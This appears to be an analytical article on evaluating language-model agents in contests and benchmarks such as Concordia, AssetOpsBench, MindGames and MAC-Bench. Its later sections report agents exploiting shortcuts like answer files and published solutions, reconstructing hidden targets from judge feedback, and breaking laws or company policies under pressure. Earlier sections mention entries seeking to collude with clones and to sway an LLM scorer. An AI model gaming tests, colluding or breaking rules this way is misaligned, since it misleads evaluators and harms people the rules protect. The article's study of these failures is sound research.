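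Organisers with a generator can easily make a thousand scenarios that differ only in starting positions or a few settings. New partners take more work if they have to be trained. ZSC-Eval trains two agents for every candidate partner before testing begins. Wang and colleagues then tested each algorithm with 20 or 30 partners, using 50 episodes per partner and five training runs, or 5,000 to 7,500 episodes per layout. In a football game with three learning players, just six partners gave 168 combinations.

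A search for the worst opponent takes even more computing. Lisý and Bowling averaged their results over 100,000 hands, and their most thorough tests needed up to eight hours for every 1,000. For agents built on language models, the cost can rule out repeated runs. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that one full run of a programming agent on the SWE-bench benchmark could cost over $8,000, and suggest that such costs are why published results rarely include error bars.

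Random variation can also produce scenarios that no longer require the intended ability. For example, if every partner in a Stag Hunt always hunts hare, an agent gains nothing by trying to cooperate. Other scenarios may be so hard that they don't show which entries are better. When Ellis and colleagues tested the leading algorithms on SMACv2, all had very low win rates in battles of 20 units against 23.

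Organisers could find the first kind by using blind agents like those in the SMAC experiment. For each new scenario, they could train one agent that sees only the time step and another that sees everything except the other players. If either scores close to a trained best response, the scenario does not test whether agents can respond to their partners. If the best response does no better than random play, the scenario is probably too hard, or the training has failed.

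Entrants also get less guidance from a varied test. A team whose agent scores well with six practice partners learns little about how the agent will do with sixty quite different ones. The teams with the most computing power can also train for the widest range of possibilities. Organisers can partly offset these problems by announcing which features will vary and how widely. If they also publish the scenario generator, entrants can practise on as many new scenarios as their computing power allows.

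## The Concordia contest and later tests of language-model agents

After the 2023 Melting Pot contest, many of the same organisers ran a successor, the Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024. Its agents were built on language models and dealt with each other in ordinary English. The organisers made the final scenarios differ more from the development scenarios than they had in 2023, and several entrants reported that their scores fell.

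### Five social dilemmas played in words

Concordia is a platform for role-playing simulations. Each agent plays a character with its own memories, personality and social position. The agent reads a description of the situation and writes what its character tries to say or do. A language model called the Game Master then determines what happens and describes it to the agents.

The organisers' report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, lists five substrates:

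| Substrate | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Discuss strategy, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, although tastes differ and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or earn a day's wage |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders |

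Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with the same limit on calls per step. The entrants wrote the code that turned an agent's observations into the model's input. This code could keep a memory, do calculations or break a decision into several questions. An entrant could overfit through it, for example by adding bargaining advice that worked on the public fruit sellers.

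A language model also scored the outcomes that the Game Master produced. An agent's words influence those outcomes, so an entrant could in principle gain points by affecting how the model reads a scene, without cooperating any better.

### What changed behind the "veil of ignorance"

Entrants to the Concordia contest had to build an agent without knowing which character it would play, in what setting or with whom. The organisers called this a "veil of ignorance", borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. They had announced in their proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, that scores would particularly reflect performance with new co-players in unforeseen scenarios.

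| Feature | Development phase | Evaluation phase |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | The five above | The same five |
| Time and place of the story | Public versions | New versions |
| Number of players | Varied | Varied again |
| Co-players | Cooperative characters written by the organisers | New characters, some of them uncooperative, then other teams' agents |

All five substrates stayed the same across the phases, so the organisers' claim that separating the phases kept entrants from exploiting particular features of the substrates is too strong. A team knew from the start that its agent would have to haggle and decide whether to strike, and could write instructions for both. The hidden scenarios tested whether those instructions worked with new people in new places, but not how an agent would handle a sixth kind of dilemma.

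During the two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent for scoring once every 24 hours, or about 60 times in all. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey afterwards, 16 said they had used these submissions to analyse their agents' performance. Teams also watched the leaderboard and tried to guess the leaders' methods from the names of their agents, so some entrants chose names that didn't reveal their methods. The leaderboard therefore helped teams imitate each other as well as adapt to the scenarios.

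### Scores and rankings

The 25 final entries and a comparison agent, the "rational agent", played 14 held-out scenarios. Their average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. On the Melting Pot scale, 1 was the best baseline's score. An agent may be unable to reach the theoretical maximum when its partners are stubborn, so 0.426 does not mean that the agents earned 43 per cent of what was attainable.

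The organisers report a standard error of 0.005, which seems too small to include the differences between scenarios. If average scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over 14 test scenarios has a standard error of about 0.05 as an estimate of the mean over the wider range of scenarios. Average scores in the contest did vary a lot, coming close to 0.9 in one scenario.

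These results also come from a small 2024 model. Far stronger models are available now, so the score is not evidence of how well current language models cooperate.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 announcement, *Concordia Contest*, says that 15 entries beat the best baseline, while the organisers' report says that five did. The figures are compatible because 15 entries ranked above the rational agent by Elo rating, but only five were significantly better in a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios.

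The report also gives two sizes for the final round, five agents in some places and six in others. Its results list six: the five entries with the highest Elo ratings, plus the rational agent. These agents played each other, and the organisers ranked them again. They checked both Elo rankings against three voting rules. The table shows each agent's place in the held-out scenarios under all four methods, and its place by Elo in the final round:

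| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final round (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

The organisers write that the top three agents were the same under every method. This is true of the final round, but in the held-out scenarios only MegaMind was in the top three under every method. The Elo ratings in those scenarios were also close. MegaMind led with 1588 points and the eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, had 1564, which means MegaMind would be expected to do better in only 53 per cent of their comparisons.

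MegaMind then came last in the final round by Elo, below even the rational agent. It chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and these may have worked better against the organisers' characters than against rival entries. But under all three voting rules, MegaMind came fourth and the rational agent came last. All four methods gave the same top three, so the final is better evidence of who won than of MegaMind's collapse.

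In the Melting Pot contest, several teams gained by recognising copies of their own agent. At least two Concordia entries tried something similar. Secret AIgent tried to detect clones so that they could cooperate, while Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy if it found them. They came 20th and 23rd by Elo, both below the rational agent. Two weak entries are too little evidence to rule out a benefit from recognition when agents communicate in words. The model may have been too limited to carry out the plan, and many participants complained that their agents said one thing and did another.

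### Which skills the scenarios tested

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they thought it required, so the results could not influence their choice of tags. They then estimated how the average agent's score changed when a tag was present. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers see this as a sign that the scenarios tested the intended skills.

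With only five substrates, though, the effect of a tag is hard to separate from the effect of the game. Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag. The need to persuade others may have lowered scores in the other four, or agents may have found Haggling's bargaining over fruit easier for another reason, such as its simple numbers. The "convention following" tag appears only in Reality Show, and "coordination" only in Pub Coordination. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need several substrates for each skill, or two versions of the same substrate, only one of which requires the skill.

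### What the drop in scores shows

The organisers warn that multiple participants reported "markedly higher" scores in development than in evaluation. They suggest the low results may reflect overfitting to particular scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate.

If the two sets of scenarios were equally hard, the drop would mean the test detected some overfitting, but it still would not have detected any tuning to the five substrates themselves.

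But the evaluation scenarios were probably harder, because the organisers had added uncooperative characters to some of them. Even a very capable agent will achieve less when others refuse to cooperate.

Chance could also explain part of the drop. The best of up to 60 development scores is likely to be a lucky one, so a team's evaluation score is likely to look low beside it even without overfitting. Participants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which would make early and late scores hard to compare.

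The evidence for the drop comes from participants' reports, and teams whose scores fell sharply had more reason to mention it than teams whose scores held steady. The organisers have released the entries' code and the version of Concordia they used, so researchers could run a better test by scoring every entry and the rational agent on both sets of scenarios with the same model. If an entry's score dropped more than the rational agent's, that would suggest tuning to the public scenarios, as in the re-test suggested for Melting Pot. The comparison would be less reliable if the organisers had also adjusted the rational agent to those scenarios.

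### A contest that published both scores

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) analyses a later contest, on maintaining industrial equipment, and reports the kind of figures that are missing for Concordia. Entrants worked with four specialised agents, which handled tasks such as reading sensor data and writing work orders. In the planning track, entrants improved the instructions that divide a job among these agents, and in the execution track they improved the code that carries out the plan. All entrants used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B.

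Teams developed their entries on 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar types of equipment.

| | Planning (20 teams) | Execution (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, scores were 11 points lower on average on the hidden scenarios, but teams that did well on the public scenarios also tended to do well on the hidden ones. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the teams ranked in a different order. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance.

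Thirteen teams are too few for such a firm conclusion. A rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The scores were also coarse: most match a whole number of scenarios out of 11, so each scenario is worth about nine points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.73 to 45.45, equivalent to going from eight scenarios to five. If an entry has a 55 per cent chance of completing each scenario, independently of the others, the difference between its scores on two sets of 11 has a standard error of about 21 points, so a fall of 27 could easily be bad luck.

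One planning entry tied for the highest public score, 72.73, but scored 54.55 on the hidden scenarios. Its code, which Patel and colleagues mark as a proxy, matches the template that every team received at the start. If the proxy is accurate, this entry had not been tuned, yet its score fell more than the average team's. Harder scenarios or luck can therefore produce a drop of this size without overfitting. However, if the hidden scenarios had been generally harder, the execution scores should have fallen too. Tuning and these other factors may each explain part of the drop, but 11 scenarios are too few to tell how much each contributed.

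The scoring formula made tuning to the public scenarios worthwhile even if none of it carried over. Each track's score was

$$C = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,\tau,$$

where τ measures how well the meaning of the output matched. The final score gave planning a weight of 0.4 and execution 0.6. On the hidden scenarios alone, with the same track weights, the winning team would have scored 45.5 and the fourth-placed team 60.0. With so few scenarios, a ranking by hidden scores would also have depended a good deal on luck, but it would not have paid teams directly for fitting the public set.

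The formula also had an error. The organisers measured τ from 0 to 1 and the other scores from 0 to 100, so a term meant to count for 10 per cent added at most 0.05 points. Putting τ on the same scale as the other scores would have swapped the top two teams.

### MindGames and the errors of opponents

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 contest in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents. The four games were a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the troop-allocation game Colonel Blotto, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which villagers try to identify hidden killers. Teams first improved their agents on an open ladder against other entries. The organisers then froze the entries and reset all ratings for the final stage.

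The reset means that a fall in rating between stages would not measure overfitting. A rating depends on the opponents, so an unchanged agent's rating will fall if weaker rivals leave. The organisers do compare the share of games in each stage that contained a rule-breaking move. It fell from 85.4 to 38.6 per cent in Codenames and from 77.9 to 50.3 per cent in Secret Mafia. The agents may have improved, but part of the change may have come from weaker ones dropping out.

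In Secret Mafia, these errors distorted the ranking. A small group of models made many of them, and the organisers found that an agent's place could depend as much on coping with opponents' mistakes as on good strategy. When entries are tested with one another, the weakest can therefore affect who wins.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem was instead that the score rewarded getting ahead of the others, even when everyone ended up with less. The player or players with the highest total received 1 point and everyone else received −1. An agent that earned 10 while the others earned 9 therefore did better than one that earned 30 while another earned 31. Three agents that always cooperated would tie and all receive 1, but any of them could win alone with a single unanswered defection.

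The "Generalization Track" combined scores from three of the contest's games, which entrants knew in advance. The team In2AI won both of the track's divisions with a model of about eight billion parameters that it had trained on the games, beating an entry that prompted the much larger GPT-5. This is an achievement in those games, but the track did not test how well entrants would perform in new ones.

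The organisers have also released a fixed set of strong entries that made few errors, so that developers can test new agents against the same opponents and compare results more easily over time. But developers can run the test as often as they like, so anyone who uses the scores to improve an agent will be using the set as a validation set.

### Optimising a team of agents against a benchmark

Developers can also automate the tuning. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite the instructions for a team of three language-model agents: a planner, an executor that takes the actions, and a critic. The program kept changes that raised the score on a benchmark. For comparison, they optimised a single agent in the same way, with the same total number of model calls during the search. All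 the agents ran on the same model, whose seven billion parameters stayed unchanged.

Dylan and colleagues treated the score used in the search as a proxy that might mislead, and based their conclusions on held-out tasks. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the results on 134 such tasks were:

| System | Share of tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent before optimisation | 0.657 | not compared here |
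| Single agent after optimisation | 0.754 | 18.0 |
| Optimised team of three | 0.769 | 32.2 |

The single agent's improvement carried over to the held-out tasks and was statistically significant. The team had the highest score and would have ranked first on a leaderboard, but it completed only two more tasks than the optimised single agent. The team completed nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent completed seven that the team failed, a difference that chance can easily explain.

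The gain did not appear on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On 80 held-out tasks, optimisation raised the single agent's score only from 0.242 to 0.245, and the team scored 0.185. The study covers one small model. Its agents worked only with partners from their own team, so it does not show how an optimised team would deal with unfamiliar agents. The held-out tasks also came from the same benchmarks as the tasks used in the search.

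### Shortcuts that hidden tasks do not remove

Language-model agents with access to files and the web can find shortcuts during the test itself. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They count a score as misleading if the record establishes three things:

1. The test exposed a shortcut, such as a published solution or a file containing the answers.
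2. The agent used it.
3. The agent received credit for the result.

In one task, the agent had to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It submitted a published solution with 60 comparisons, showed no sign of searching for one itself, and received full marks. Even if the agent broke no rule, the score could mislead readers, who may take it as evidence that the agent can discover a solution when it shows that the agent can reproduce a known one.

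Shao and colleagues measure the effect as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could make this comparison, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 1.00 means full marks with the shortcut and none without it.

These figures come only from cases where a shortcut existed, so they do not estimate how much benchmark scores are inflated in general. Shao and colleagues found evidence that shortcuts existed and were used in 67.0 per cent of the records from the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7 per cent of the tasks in the AutoLab benchmark. A language model made the initial judgements, and the researchers checked them against the logs, the submitted work and the grader's output.

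Holding out tasks does not help if the hidden tasks contain the same kind of shortcut. An agent that looks for answer files will find them in a new task as easily as in an old one, so its public and hidden scores can match. The secret signals in Melting Pot had the same effect.

Agents can also exploit repeated feedback within a single test. Shao and colleagues cite EdgeBench, which reports that agents reconstructed hidden targets from feedback and overfitted to random settings that the judge reused. An agent can make many attempts in one run, whereas contest entrants need weeks of submissions to learn from a leaderboard in this way.

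### Scoring how an agent reaches its goal

Another response is to count broken rules as well as completed tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, built MAC-Bench to test whether agents follow laws and company policies when doing so makes a task harder. A series of language-model agents creates each test:

1. One agent reads legal texts and security standards and turns them into separate rules that a program can check.
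2. Another writes a task in which breaking a rule would help, and adds pressure on the agent to do so.
3. A third builds a simulated workplace with databases, files and online services.
4. The agent under test does the task, and the system checks everything it did against the rules.

The task might be to produce a report on a department's salaries. The mildest version is a polite request, while in a harsher one a senior manager demands the report at once and describes what will happen if it is late. The pressure can come from authority, urgency, an appeal to sympathy or deliberately vague instructions.

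The finished report may look the same whether or not the agent checked that the manager was allowed to see the salaries, so the system has to examine the steps as well as the result. Suppose an agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 but breaks a rule in 30 of those 90. Its plain success rate is 0.90, but its score is 0.60 if only successes within the rules count. An agent that refuses every request would break no rules but would score zero on both measures. Zhao and colleagues use two measures of their own, one that weights success by compliance and another that quantifies strategic rule-breaking. They report that success and compliance often conflict in leading models.

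The system creates each scenario when the test runs, but developers can still tune an agent to the kinds of scenario the system produces, as they can with any generator. An agent that has learned to be careful whenever a manager is in a hurry may pass thousands of new versions of that scenario and still break the same rule when nobody is applying pressure and the only reason to skip the check is to save time. The score also covers only the rules that the first agent extracted correctly, so breaking an obligation missing from its list doesn't lower the score.
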